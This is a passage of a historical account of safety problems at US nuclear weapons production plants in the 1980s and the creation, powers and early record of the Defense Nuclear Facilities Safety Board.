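A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and the higher its power was, the more heat it produces. If the normal cooling fails, an emergency system has to remove that heat before the fuel melts. The capacity of the emergency system therefore limits the power at which operators can safely run the reactor.

From 1979 to 1986, four reactors at Savannah River ran at power levels "substantially higher" than their emergency cooling could handle in an accident, according to a Senate report that Offenhauer quotes. GAO's *Management and Safety Issues Concerning DOE's Production Reactors at Savannah River, S.C* (1987) found that the reactors had run for about six years at a level that "may have been unsafe". In 1986 the plant's operator, the chemical company Du Pont, cut the reactors' power by 26 per cent. Offenhauer attributes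 the cut to pressure from the National Academy of Sciences, which was then studying the reactors, and from Glenn's committee.

The 26 per cent reduction was not enough, and in February 1988 the department lowered the power of one reactor by more than another 10 per cent, the third reduction in 14 months. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Again Cuts Carolina Reactor Power* reports that managers called this "routine", but others said Du Pont's scientists had insisted on it. The scientists had discovered a fundamental error in the calculations that had justified the reactors' power levels for decades. Outsiders had started the questioning, but they would have struggled to find that error without the contractor's data and scientists.

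GAO also criticised how Du Pont looked for cracks in the reactor tanks. Du Pont inspected the tanks visually, which could not cover all the welds. The commercial nuclear industry and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission preferred ultrasonic testing, but Du Pont did not plan to begin even partial ultrasonic tests until 1988.

Shortly after the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986, Energy Secretary John Herrington asked for an independent assessment of what the accident meant for 11 of the department's larger reactors. The resulting National Academies study, *Safety Issues at the Defense Production Reactors*, covers four of them, the N-reactor at Hanford and three at Savannah River. The reviewers' experience came largely from commercial and naval reactors, so they knew what better-run programmes looked like.

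The Academy's study, released in October 1987, found that the department's reactors were old but did not share the inherent instability of the Chernobyl design. It was severely critical on most other points. Nobody properly understood how the reactors would behave in certain accidents that civilian plants had to be able to withstand, such as a loss of coolant, or how much radioactive material their filters would hold back in a major accident. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) quoted the study as saying that the Academy "cannot . . . rule out" a severe accident, and reported that department officials acknowledged many of the shortcomings.

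The study traced much of this to the department's management of its contractors, which the study called "a loose-knit system of largely self-regulated contractors". The department had relied almost entirely on the contractors to identify safety problems and propose remedies, partly because they had more technical ability than its own staff. As a result, it often lacked the expertise to check their work. The Academy recommended a standing committee of outside experts. Herrington appointed one in 1987 and chose the members himself.

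### The department's good accident record

The Energy Department and its supporters made a reasonable but limited reply. They conceded that the environmental record was terrible, but told Congress in 1987 that critics were confusing pollution with safety, and that the safety record was good or even "excellent". They cited rates of accidents, injuries and lost work days, and pointed out that workers' exposure to radiation had fallen since 1974.

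Figures like these give some indication of how a plant treats its workers from day to day, but very little of its risk of a rare disaster. A reactor can run for six years with inadequate emergency cooling and add nothing to the accident statistics, as long as its normal cooling never fails. The department's own studies of workers' health were less reassuring than the accident figures. They had found elevated risks of death from cancer and other diseases in 12 groups of its radiation workers, though some witnesses distrusted the research because the department funded nearly all of it.

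The department also knew less about its accident record than it had thought. At a hearing in September 1988, Congress released a 1985 memorandum in which a Du Pont supervisor had ranked, for superiors, the 30 most significant incidents at the Savannah River reactors since 1957. The Associated Press reported that fuel rods had melted in one incident and that a chain reaction had nearly gone out of control in another. Headquarters learned of these accidents only because its inspectors were investigating a power surge during the start-up of the P-reactor that August. GAO told the same hearing that the start-up raised the question of "who is really in control", the department or its contractors.

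The memorandum prompted heavy press coverage. In the last three months of Ronald Reagan's presidency, the *New York Times* ran 85 articles on the weapons complex, 39 of them on the front page.

### The FBI at Rocky Flats

On 6 June 1989, FBI and EPA agents arrived at Rocky Flats with a warrant to search for evidence of environmental crimes, including illegal handling of hazardous waste. It was highly unusual for one part of the federal government to search another's site. Ten years earlier the search would have made little legal sense, because the Department of Energy was still insisting that the hazardous waste law didn't apply to it.

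Within months, Rockwell lost the contract to run the plant. In March 1992 it pleaded guilty to ten offences under RCRA and the Clean Water Act, five of them felonies, and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individual at Rockwell or the department, and some members of the grand jury, which had spent more than two years on the case, objected publicly.

Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers, investigators working for prosecutors could enter a site without the department's permission and seize documents, and the contractor had to answer to a judge. The government had long been unable to punish a contractor without hurting its own production, but this mattered much less to prosecutors, who had no production target.

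But prosecutors can bring a case only after someone has broken a criminal law. Rockwell's offences concerned waste and water. In the autumn of 1988, several months before the raid, the department had shut Building 771 at Rocky Flats after three people were exposed to radioactive material, as Time's *Bad Scene at Rocky Flats* reports. That was a matter of nuclear safety, and the decision to close or reopen the building was the department's.

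### Fining the government

Punishing the department was harder than punishing a contractor. Ohio had sued it over Fernald, and the two sides settled everything except the state's demand for civil penalties, which the Environmental Law Reporter (1992) puts at $250,000. The department fought that claim up to the Supreme Court, although the sum was small next to the more than $8 billion a year it had been requesting for its nuclear defence work.

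A state cannot normally collect fines from the federal government unless Congress has clearly agreed to it. The department accepted that Congress had agreed to "coercive" fines, which a court imposes to make an agency obey an order, but denied that Congress had agreed to "punitive" fines for past violations. In *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court held that neither the Clean Water Act nor RCRA allowed a state to collect punitive fines from the federal government.

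This left federal plants with less reason than companies to obey the waste rules. A company that broke them could expect to be fined, while a federal plant could keep breaking them until a court ordered it to stop, and owe nothing for past violations. Congress dealt with part of the problem within six months by passing the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which President George H. W. Bush signed in October 1992. The act made federal agencies liable for state fines under RCRA, including fines for past violations. It gave the department a three-year grace period for storing mixed waste, much of which nobody could yet treat, and required it to draw up treatment plans. Congress did not change the Clean Water Act, so the department remained immune from punitive fines under that law.

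Taxpayers fund the agency that pays such a fine and, in a sense, the state that collects it, so the money probably mattered less than the publicity and the trouble. A manager who has to explain a fine to headquarters, and then to a congressional committee, has a reason to avoid the next one. Cleanup orders were far more expensive than fines. GAO expected that bringing the weapons sites into compliance with environmental law might cost more than $1 billion, and that cleaning the groundwater at a single site could easily cost hundreds of millions.

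### Dangers that waste law did not cover

Pollution law gave the states, EPA and the courts more power over the weapons plants than any outsider had held since 1946. Permits could prevent harm, because an operator had to show in advance how it would handle its waste. But enforcement mostly came late. The mercury had already left Y-12 by the time LEAF sued, and Fernald had been leaking uranium for about 30 years before Glenn held a hearing.

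The larger gap was in what RCRA covered. A waste inspector could not tell Savannah River how much power to draw from a reactor, or make Du Pont test its tanks with ultrasound. At Rocky Flats, the department had built a new plutonium building, Building 371, to reduce workers' exposure to radiation and the danger to the public from earthquakes and high winds. Design problems kept it from ever working fully, and repairs would cost about $450 million, so the plant kept processing plutonium in the old buildings that 371 was supposed to replace. RCRA did not require the department to fix Building 371.

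Hanford's waste tanks were an intermediate case, because they held waste but the feared accident was an explosion. Robert Alvarez, an aide to Glenn, warned Congress that hydrogen might build up in the tanks if their ventilation failed, and pointed to a Soviet waste tank that had exploded in 1957 and contaminated several hundred square miles. A waste permit could help with leaks and record-keeping, but in 1987 the department and its contractors were still responsible for understanding the chemistry inside the tanks and judging whether the ventilation was reliable. Congress was by then considering several bills to bring in an outside safety body.

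## The design of an advisory board with power to demand answers, 1987 and 1988

By May 1987 the Energy Department had conceded that its nuclear sites needed permanent outside oversight, though a year earlier it had told auditors that another layer of review would add nothing. Congress then spent 16 months arguing over how much power the overseer should have, especially whether it could give orders to the people who made the country's warheads.

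Democrats had just taken control of the Senate, which made John Glenn chairman of the Governmental Affairs Committee and Sam Nunn of Georgia chairman of the Armed Services Committee. Glenn could write a safety bill and hold hearings on it, but Nunn's committee had jurisdiction over the weapons complex, so a bill had to satisfy both. Offenhauer, whose history is the main source for the debate, is sympathetic to the final compromise.

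### Three bills

The simplest proposal was H.R. 783, a House bill that would have put the weapons complex under the NRC. Robert Alvarez, an aide to Glenn, and Dan Reicher of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, favoured NRC regulation.

The NRC didn't want the job. Its representatives told Congress that it lacked the resources and that weapons reactors differed technically from power reactors. They added that the commission had never dealt with weapons production and couldn't handle some of the security questions. A spokesman said the NRC valued "the clear distinction between military and civilian uses of atomic energy".

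Congress could have solved the first of these problems with money. The technical differences were real, but any new body would also have had to hire people who understood the plants. NRC (2000) later testified to Congress that it could be the sole outside regulator of the department's nuclear safety if Congress wished, and that its existing rules could resolve most of the issues raised by a trial at three sites. The 1987 obstacles were evidently not permanent, although by 2000 the arms race was over and the job had become easier. The objection to mixing civilian and military work was harder to answer, because more money would not have resolved it.

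Representative Norman Dicks of Washington, the state that contains Hanford, proposed a new agency under a single administrator. Under his bill, H.R. 2047, the administrator could suspend operations or construction at any defence nuclear plant after finding that public health and safety was "not reasonably protected". The administrator would also set binding standards for radioactive emissions and report to Congress every three months on whether the department was meeting them. A single administrator could decide faster than a committee and would be clearly accountable, but a president who cared mostly about production would have had to find only one compliant appointee.

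Glenn's bill, S. 1085, created a board of three nuclear safety experts. The president would appoint them to fixed terms with the Senate's approval, and no more than two could belong to the same party. Glenn insisted that the board would only advise. It could not set standards or shut anything down.

The procedure after a recommendation was what set Glenn's board apart from the advisory panels that the department had been ignoring for decades. Peach (1987), in *Key Elements of Effective Independent Oversight of DOE's Nuclear Facilities*, described the terms to Nunn's committee. If the board considered a recommendation important to public health or safety, the department could refuse it on only three grounds:

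- The measure was technically or economically infeasible. The president then had to certify agreement to Congress or order the department to carry the measure out.
- Congress had not provided the money. The plant then had to close unless the president asked Congress for the funds.
- The president had exempted the plant in the "paramount national security interest", for up to a year at a time.

Glenn was right that the board couldn't close a plant by itself. But its recommendation could lead to a closure if funding was lacking and the president did nothing, so critics had some reason to call such recommendations effectively mandatory.

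### Safety rulings as disarmament

The department and the Pentagon feared an overseer that could, in effect, stop production. Their strongest example was tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the explosive power of thermonuclear weapons. Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years, so a warhead loses around 5 per cent of its tritium each year and has to be replenished. The Savannah River reactors were the country's only source, and they were already running at reduced power. They argued that if outsiders closed the reactors on safety grounds, the United States would be "unilaterally disarming".

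That argument is strong against a closure lasting many years but much weaker against a power to order a pause, since the stockpile would lose less than 3 per cent of its tritium in six months without new supplies. It also didn't apply to plutonium, which has a half-life of 24,000 years. Energy Secretary John Herrington said the country was "awash in plutonium". Arms reductions later removed the immediate need for new tritium, because the government could recover it from retired warheads, but nobody at the 1987 hearings could count on that.

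The department's supporters had a better argument about money. The plants were old and had many defects. A board that looked only at safety might make the department spend heavily on a building it planned to replace, and so delay the safer replacement. The Armed Services Committee wanted the energy secretary to weigh that trade-off. But putting off repairs was also risky, as at Fernald, which had decayed while the department considered closing it.

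Under Secretary Joseph Salgado argued that publicity would make coercion unnecessary. He said the department had been able to ignore its old advisers because few people knew what they had advised, and that a secretary who had to answer in public would take more care. Glenn was less confident, because much of what the board and the department needed to discuss was classified. He reasoned that if the public couldn't read a dispute, the president should settle it, as someone with a security clearance and authority over the secretary.

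Both sides wanted the public to trust the new board. The department hoped to rebuild its plants at enormous cost and needed Congress to fund the work. A board widely seen as a rubber stamp would not have helped it get the money, so supporters of production accepted more independence than they might have liked.

### The auditors' five requirements

GAO did not insist on any particular kind of overseer. It offered a test that Congress could apply to all of them. Peach told Nunn's committee in October 1987 that effective oversight needed five things:

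- Independence. The department must not influence the overseer's funding, staffing or choice of topics.
- Technical expertise, among the staff as well as the leaders. Otherwise the overseer would depend on the department for its facts.
- The ability to review sites as needed, even daily, with clear access to plants and records.
- Clear authority to require the department to address its findings and recommendations.
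- A system for giving the public its findings, unless they were classified.

To explain why a duty to respond mattered, Peach described the Roddis panel, a group of outside experts the department had asked to review the N-reactor at Hanford. The panel raised fundamental safety questions and recommended improvements. Almost all of these had already appeared in the department's own internal studies, so the panel added little technical knowledge and was useful mostly because it made known problems harder to ignore. Several months after receiving the panel's reports, the department temporarily shut the reactor, ahead of schedule, to upgrade its safety systems. But it had no obligation to carry out the recommendations or to explain why it hadn't.

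The wording of the fourth requirement varies between sources. Peach asked in testimony for authority to make the department "address" recommendations. GAO's online summary of an earlier version, from June 1987, describes authority to "force DOE to comply" with them, which would make the overseer a regulator. The power to force only a reply is weaker and was fairly new in 1987. GAO later asked for more, and its 2008 version of the list includes enforcement.

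GAO judged that S. 1085 met all five requirements. It then applied them to the 12-member committee that Herrington had appointed in 1987. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1988) found that the committee lacked both independence and authority. The secretary chose its members, the department paid for its work, and the committee had to coordinate with the secretary before taking up a new subject. Its charter described it as "solely advisory", so the secretary owed it no explanation. The charter also left unclear whether Congress or the public would see its findings. Keith Fultz, a senior GAO official, told a House subcommittee in *Environmental, Safety, and Health Oversight of the Department of Energy's Operations* that the committee was more an extension of the department's own safety programme than a separate body. A later secretary could also have abolished it.

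### How the Armed Services Committee narrowed Glenn's bill

A subcommittee under Senator James Exon of Nebraska held five days of hearings on S. 1085 in October and November 1987. The full committee then rewrote the bill, and most of its changes became law.

The committee's main complaint was that Glenn's text set no threshold of risk. It objected in its report that a small accidental release "potentially has the same standing" as a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Sensible experts would probably ignore trivial dangers, but the committee thought citizens' groups might sue to make the board pursue them. This prospect was described in the hearings as "a potential field day for outside intervenors".

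The committee took its safety standard from civilian licensing. The board would ask whether the public had adequate protection, meaning reasonable assurance that operating a plant would not endanger people's health and safety. This standard did not require zero risk, a goal the committee "categorically" rejected. The committee expected the same general level of safety at weapons plants as at commercial ones, but accepted that the detailed requirements might differ where the plants did.

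The department had a policy that its plants should be as safe as comparable commercial ones, but GAO found that it had never clearly defined the policy or systematically checked its plants against it. In March 1987 the department's safety chief had sent colleagues a list of 21 NRC rules completed since 1981, some of which were missing from the department's own order on standards. A review of the Savannah River reactors against 55 commercial design criteria found that they didn't fully meet 16 of them. For example, nobody had shown that the computers that activated the backup shutdown system would survive an earthquake. Congress therefore put a review of the department's standards, and of how well it applied them, first on the new board's list of duties.

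A closely related dispute was over cost. The committee wanted to filter out expensive recommendations that would do little for public safety. Glenn's bill would have required the department to show that a measure was infeasible. The final law instead requires the board to "consider the technical and economic feasibility" of its recommendations, which shifts some of the burden to the board. But the board doesn't have to prove that a measure is affordable, and the law sets no numerical test of costs against benefits.

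The committee also cut back the president's role. Glenn had wanted the president to settle any important disagreement between the board and the secretary. Opponents replied that minor disputes would reach the White House, and that the threat of taking them there would make the board and the secretary adversaries when they needed to solve technical problems together. Under the final law, the president decides only when the board finds an "imminent or severe threat" to public health and safety. The committee's example of such a threat was the Savannah River reactors running at excessive power. Glenn's provision for closing a plant that lacked money for repairs was dropped.

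The board's mandate mostly excluded environmental cleanup, on the ground that the Environmental Protection Agency and the states already regulated it. But the committee accepted that the board should look at unintended releases of radioactivity from operating plants. The final law also covered the tanks of high-level waste at Hanford and Savannah River.

For new plants, the board must review the design before construction starts and keep monitoring the work. But under the law, nothing the board does or fails to do in this review "may delay or prevent" the secretary from building. Unlike a utility, the department could build while the board still objected, though it risked having to rebuild something expensive.

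The rewritten bill sat in the Senate for months before its provisions passed as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which President Reagan signed on 29 September 1988. The worst of the press coverage of Savannah River's accidents began in the following weeks, too late to help those who had wanted a stronger law. Glenn called the result "a scaled-down version of my proposal". Congress required the board to report after five years on whether it needed more power, including power to enforce. In 1989, before that report was due, Representative David Skaggs of Colorado, where Rocky Flats stood, drafted an amendment to give the board enforcement powers.

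### What the board can and cannot do

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) has five members, two more than Glenn proposed. They must be civilians and respected experts in nuclear safety. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent to staggered, renewable five-year terms. *42 USC 2286* allows no more than three members from one party. The 1988 law let the board hire up to 100 staff and bring in outside specialists.

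The board chooses its own subjects. It can inspect sites, commission studies, hold public hearings, and subpoena documents and witnesses. It can also require the department to supply information on a matter the board has raised. The department's contractors must cooperate too, which was important because they often knew more about the plants than the department did.

Peach had asked Congress to make the board responsible for reviewing the plants' safety analysis reports. The law gives the board access to these reports but says only that it "may" analyse them, so the review is optional. Peach had more success in asking for an annual report to Congress, in which the board must list the outstanding safety problems and assess which improvements came from its own work. Glenn's sponsors had earlier dropped a plan to assess every site each year because it would have needed a very large staff.

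The 1988 law entitled the board to "ready access" to sites, people and information. In 2019, after disputes with the department, Congress changed this to "prompt and unfettered access" and applied it to plants regardless of the hazard category the secretary had assigned them. The same amendment bars the board from publishing information that other laws protect, including records of the department's internal deliberations. The board must also report to Congress every six months on any written request that the secretary has denied. DNFSB (2026) cites this duty at the start of its July letter.

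The board cannot write binding rules, fine anyone or halt work. According to DNFSB's *Our Mission and History*, its mission is to advise the secretary in the secretary's role as "operator and regulator" of the sites. Critics had wanted to separate those two roles since the 1970s, but the statute leaves both with the secretary.

The table compares the new board with Herrington's committee on GAO's five requirements.

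| Requirement | Herrington's committee, 1987 | Safety Board, 1988 law |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Not met: the secretary chose the members and the department paid | Met: the president appoints, and the board sets its own agenda |
| Expertise | No objection from GAO | Met: expert members and a technical staff |
| Access for reviews | No objection from GAO | Met on paper: access to sites, staff, contractors and records |
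| Authority to require a response | Not met | Met: the secretary must answer, but need not comply |
| Published findings | Unclear | Met, except for classified material |

GAO said that the law "incorporates many features GAO recommended" but that it was too soon to tell how effective the board could be. The board is independent of the department but not of the president, who appoints both the board and the secretary and can leave the board's seats empty. In 2025, GAO warned that the board would lose its ability to issue recommendations or hold hearings if it fell to one member.

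The federal appeals court in Washington held that the board "does considerably more than merely offer advice" because it investigates, evaluates standards and "forces public decisions about health and safety". DNFSB (2000) quoted this passage to Congress. The board had an obvious interest in quoting it, but the description fits the procedure that Congress wrote for the board's formal recommendations.

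### One recommendation, from draft to completion

Suppose the board concludes that the air filters in a plutonium building could fail in a fire, and that the department should replace them. U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out what happens next. The days in the table run from the date of the draft, assuming that the board sends and publishes its recommendation on the same day, the secretary accepts it, and everyone uses all the time allowed.

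| Step | Time allowed | Day, without extensions | Day, with extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board sends the secretary a draft with its evidence | At least 30 days before the final version | 0 | 0 |
| Secretary comments on the draft | 30 days, or longer if the board agrees | 30 | 30 |
| Board sends and publishes the final recommendation | Publication "promptly" after the secretary receives it | 30 | 30 |
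| Public comments on the recommendation | 30 days from publication | 60 | 60 |
| Secretary accepts or rejects it, in whole or part, and publishes the answer | 45 days from publication, plus up to 45 if the board agrees | 75 | 120 |
| Public comments on the answer | 30 days from its publication | 105 | 150 |
| Secretary sends the board an implementation plan | 90 days from publication of the final decision, plus 45 if the secretary gives the board and Congress reasons | 165 | 255 |
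| Department finishes the work | One year from the plan | 530 | 620 |

The filters should therefore be in place about a year and a half after the draft, or a little over 20 months with the extensions shown. The secretary may start replacing them without waiting for the plan.

Congress added the draft stage in 2013. It lets the department correct mistakes before they become public, which is useful when the board is reviewing a complicated plant. It also gives the department a month or more to argue privately for a softer recommendation. The public has some protection against this because the board must publish the secretary's related correspondence with the final version, except for classified or otherwise restricted information.

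If the secretary rejects the recommendation, the board must either reaffirm or revise it, but the law sets no deadline for doing so. Once the secretary receives the board's notice, the secretary has 30 days to make a final decision, publish it with reasons, and send a written report to six committees of Congress. The statute lets a second refusal stand, but the secretary must make both refusals in public and explain the decision to the committees that control the department's budget.

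Even after accepting a recommendation, the secretary can delay or avoid carrying it out. If the work will take more than a year, the secretary must tell Congress why and when it will finish, but the law sets no final limit. The secretary can also determine that a measure is impracticable for budgetary reasons, or that it would interfere with meeting the number of warheads the president has ordered. The secretary must then report this to the president and the six committees. Glenn's bill would have closed the plant if the president did not respond when money was short, but the 1988 law requires only the report. This part of the law sets no penalty for a missed deadline, so enforcement depends on whether someone in Congress chooses to ask.

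For an imminent or severe threat, the board follows a faster route, with no draft and no comment period. It sends its recommendation to the energy secretary and the president at the same time, and informs the secretary of defence. The energy secretary advises the president, who decides whether to accept the recommendation and must promptly give the committees the decision and the reasons. Although it is meant for emergencies, this is the only route with no fixed deadline for a decision. Had the board existed when the Savannah River reactors were running at too high a power, it could have sent the president a recommendation within hours, but the reactors could have kept running that way until the president, the department or Du Pont chose to reduce the power.

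## The Safety Board at work, and the licensing plan that was dropped, 1989 to 2000

The Safety Board's first five members took office in October 1989. They issued seven sets of formal recommendations in their first year and six in their second, mostly about Savannah River, Rocky Flats and Hanford. Savannah River's reactors and Rocky Flats' plutonium buildings were all shut down, and the Energy Department wanted to restart them, so the board had an obvious opportunity to ask whether the facilities were ready. Offenhauer describes both restarts in detail, drawing largely on the board's reports and hearings.

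### Restarting a reactor at Savannah River

The board's first recommendation, in February 1990, was about training for reactor operators and supervisors, which the department had not properly specified. The board asked the department to decide what these workers had to know, compare this with what the NRC required of people in similar jobs at civilian plants, and test everyone with written and oral examinations. The department would then rebuild its training to fill the gaps. John Crawford led the board's work on this. He had made much the same complaint as a department official in 1981, but this time the secretary had to respond by a deadline.

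Energy Secretary James Watkins sent the board a plan in July 1990, and the department later added a supplement to fill gaps the board had found. The retraining concentrated on the crews of the K-reactor, which was due to start first. Board members, staff and consultants spent more than 300 hours watching those crews in the plant and in a control-room simulator. By December 1991 Crawford thought their discipline was approaching that of a navy nuclear plant. Another member, Herbert Kouts, said the operators had at first asked why anyone was bothering people who had run a safe plant for years, but had since become enthusiastic. Both men were judging a reform they had asked for, though Crawford could compare the crews with the navy's.

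A second recommendation, in March 1991, dealt with how the department decided that a safety problem was solved. The contractor kept a list of problems, some of which it had to fix before the restart because they affected whether the reactor could shut down safely after an earthquake, a fire or a loss of coolant. When the contractor considered a problem solved, it wrote up its reasons. The board wanted fuller explanations, and wanted the department to check the evidence behind them. In the 1980s the department had mostly accepted what its contractors told it.

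The remaining question was at what power to run the reactor. On 13 December 1991 Watkins authorised a restart at 30 per cent of the reactor's historical full power. Six days later the board agreed in a formal recommendation that this level posed no undue risk, provided the department finished a list of improvements. The board did not accept going much higher, because the evidence that the emergency system could cool the reactor after a large loss of coolant was not good enough. It asked for better studies before any increase. The same weakness had worried GAO and the National Academies in 1987.

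The K-reactor ran only briefly, in 1992. The department put it on standby in 1993 and shut it permanently in 1996 because the end of the Cold War had removed the immediate need for new tritium. Nobody therefore found out how the retrained crews would have performed over several years of production. The board's influence is also hard to separate from that of Watkins, who had been pressing for a change of culture at the site and had himself delayed the restart. The board could at least keep asking awkward questions after an official had declared a problem closed, and it asked some of them in public, at eight meetings and hearings.

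### Plutonium work at Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats had stopped its plutonium work in 1989. In April 1990 the department revealed that about 62 pounds of plutonium had collected in the plant's ventilation ducts. Too much plutonium in one place can start a nuclear chain reaction, which could expose nearby workers to dangerous radiation, though it would not explode like a bomb. A department official said that, on the most cautious assumptions, a chain reaction couldn't start with less than 400 grams. The ducts held about 70 times that amount, though it was spread among several buildings.

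In June the board recommended removing enough plutonium to rule out a chain reaction before work resumed in each building, then removing more and keeping it from accumulating again. The department responded by inspecting the ducts systematically, making a mock-up where crews could rehearse, and writing a separate procedure for each duct.

The board had also asked for an operational readiness review of each building, a check just before restart that the staff, procedures and equipment are fit for the work. The first was for Building 559, a chemistry laboratory. The department carried out the review before it had fixed safety problems it already knew about, so the building couldn't yet be ready. In September 1991 the board told the department to repeat the review once it had resolved or nearly resolved those problems and the contractor had stated in writing that it was ready to proceed. The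 department finished the new review in January 1992, the board found it adequate, and the laboratory received permission to restart.

By then Congress had passed a law, in December 1991, that barred any plutonium production building at Rocky Flats from resuming work until the board determined that the public had adequate protection. The board had this power nowhere else, and its approval worked much like a licence to restart those buildings.

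The board later cleared Buildings 559, 707, 371 and 771, according to its *Report to Congress on the Role of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety* (1998). The episode is limited evidence against the fear that an outsider with the power to stop work would never let a weapons plant reopen. The country stopped producing new weapons in 1992, so a delay at Rocky Flats then did little harm to the arsenal. The board also held this power over only one plant, where it already knew the buildings well.

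### Every recommendation accepted, often slowly

By November 1998 the board had issued 38 sets of recommendations, 174 in all, and the department had not rejected any. Offenhauer reports that the department rejected none in the board's first 20 years. This was a remarkable record compared with that of the advisers whom the Atomic Energy Commission had ignored. But only 21 of the 38 sets were closed by 1998, and the board had closed some of those because newer recommendations replaced them. Some of the other 17 were recent, so not all of them were late.

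The department could accept a board recommendation and then do little about it. In March 1990 the board recommended that the department identify the safety standards that applied at its main sites, judge whether they were adequate, and find out whether the sites followed them. The department agreed. Fourteen months later the board complained to Watkins that the department had assessed only two of its orders, and those superficially. The department's size was part of the problem, since a single revised order could attract 800 comments from its offices and contractors. In 1995 the board replaced the recommendation with a broader one.

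The board made three recommendations about determining what was in Hanford's waste tanks. Its experts found no imminent danger of explosion in the old single-walled tanks, but their questions led to the discovery of a possibly more serious build-up of hydrogen in some newer double-walled ones. The board recommended continuous monitoring in March 1990. It judged the department's plan "insufficiently responsive" and issued a more detailed recommendation that October. It issued the third in July 1993, after the department's own auditors had found significant weaknesses in how Hanford was sampling the tanks.

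The department did better with dangers it could deal with quickly. In 1994 the board asked it to stabilise the nuclear material left behind when production stopped. The department repackaged plutonium stored in contact with plastic, which could generate hydrogen gas, and turned some plutonium solutions into safer solids. Work that needed years of planning went less well. In 1990 the department had started decommissioning Hanford's main plant for processing used reactor fuel, which left the remaining fuel stranded in leak-prone basins. In January 2000 the board issued another recommendation to get the department to set priorities for the material it had still not stabilised.

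The board acknowledged the pattern in its fifth annual report to Congress. It had little difficulty getting information or persuading secretaries to accept its advice. It wrote that the problem was "subsequent inaction and failure to implement recommendations". It still told Congress that it needed no further powers, because it thought better planning and engineers would speed up the department more than enforcement would.

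The perfect acceptance rate probably also owes something to the board's practice of settling many matters in conversation, without a formal recommendation. In one example from GAO's review of the board's first year, the department changed how it assessed the earthquake resistance of the Savannah River reactors after private discussions with the board. GAO approved of the change but not of holding the discussions in private. If the public couldn't see such exchanges, it had little more reason for confidence than when the department had overseen itself.

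The board promised better records, but it refused to keep a greater distance from the department. Kouts told senators that the board had met about Hanford's hydrogen problem the day it learned of it and discussed it with the department the next day, which would have been impossible if the board had been required to give a week or two of public notice. Environmental groups sued to open the board's meetings. In 1990 an appeals court ruled that the open-meetings law applied to the board, but in 1992 the same court allowed it to discuss its formal recommendations in private.

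### Safety terms in the contracts

In 1995 the Board replaced its recommendation on standards with one that led to Integrated Safety Management, a single method for planning hazardous work. Until then the department had run separate programmes to protect the public, workers and the environment, with different people in charge of each. The new method had five steps: define the work, analyse its hazards, set controls, do the work within those controls, and use the results to improve the next job. For example, a crew taking apart a contaminated glove box would first agree exactly what to cut, then consider what might burn, leak or fall, and decide on ventilation, protective clothing and fire precautions before starting work.

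O'Leary, the energy secretary from 1993, committed the department to using the method at ten facilities. Her successor, Federico Peña, extended it to all highly hazardous work. In 1999 Peña's successor, Bill Richardson, ordered every site to adopt it by September 2000.

Joseph DiNunno, who joined the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1992 and did much to develop the method, also proposed the authorisation agreements that gave it some legal force. Since the Atomic Energy Commission's time, the government had written safety orders without always putting them into its contracts. An authorisation agreement listed the conditions under which a contractor could do particular hazardous work and bound the contractor to them. The board counted 40 agreements in November 1998, covering 77 facilities and activities. By late 1999 there were more than 100 agreements.

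The board called these agreements the contractual equivalent of licences. Like licences, they tied specific conditions to a specific operation, but the department that granted them also needed the work done. In 1998 the agreement for the plutonium building at Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, did not meet the board's expectations, and Livermore did not require agreements for its lower-hazard nuclear buildings.

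Adopting the method also did not guarantee that people used it well. In September 2004 the board warned the department that safety management at Hanford's tank farms was "failing to control work activities adequately", after a series of incidents in which one worker received an excessive dose of radiation.

### Fines that some contractors did not pay

The Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988 had already given the department another way to discipline its contractors, by letting it fine those that broke its nuclear safety rules. The government covers contractors' liability for nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act, so they have less to lose from an accident than a company that must pay for the damage. By the late 1990s the maximum fine was $110,000 per violation per day.

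The department had to turn its safety requirements into enforceable rules before it could fine anyone. GAO (1999) told Congress that in 11 years the department had done this for only two of the 11 areas it originally proposed: workers' protection from radiation, and quality assurance, which covers how contractors plan and carry out their work. Training, the subject of the board's first recommendation, was among the nine areas left out.

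The fines were also small. In 1998 the Department of Energy issued 13 notices of violation across the country, 11 of them with penalties, totaling $1,235,000. In 1999 it issued ten notices and imposed $1,072,500 in penalties. By comparison, Rockwell had paid $18.5 million in 1992 for its environmental crimes at Rocky Flats alone.

The law exempted certain nonprofit contractors from paying penalties, though they could still receive notices of violation. GAO's *DOE's Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program* (1999) found that about $605,000 of the $1.8 million assessed, or a third, went unpaid for this reason. The Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, noted in a digest of GAO's work that the exempt contractors included the University of California. The university ran Los Alamos, where the first atomic bombs were designed. GAO thought the exemption might no longer be needed, but the department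 wanted to extend it to every nonprofit contractor, subcontractor and supplier.

Enforcement relied heavily on contractors to find and report their own violations, as the Department of Energy's *Inspection Report* on Oak Ridge explains. In 1999 they reported 229 possible violations, and enforcement staff looked into another 617 issues that nobody had entered in the reporting system. GAO still thought the programme worthwhile because it made safety problems more visible, put more emphasis on fixing them, and was relatively independent of the officials who ran production. But the department was deciding whether to fine companies for failures in work that it had ordered and supervised.

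### The Ahearne committee's case for a regulator

In February 1994 Representative George Miller of California introduced a bill that would have required the NRC to license all the department's new nuclear weapons and research facilities. A commission would have considered the existing ones. John Ahearne, a former chairman of the NRC, testified that the NRC should regulate the defence plants. John Conway, the Safety Board's chairman, testified against the bill. The bill never left committee.

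O'Leary then took up the question, and in January 1995 she announced an advisory committee chaired by Ahearne and Gerard Scannell, a former head of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most American workplaces. The Department of Energy (1995) said it had chosen the 25 members to balance public, government, tribal, regulatory and industry interests. But one of the two chairmen had already given Congress his opinion on the question.

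That December, the committee recommended that outsiders regulate essentially all aspects of safety at the department's nuclear sites. Its main argument was the old one about conflict of interest, which it said secrecy had made worse. It also argued that the public would not believe the department's assurances until someone independent could enforce the rules. It cited widespread contamination and the enormous cost of cleanup as proof that "self-regulation has failed".

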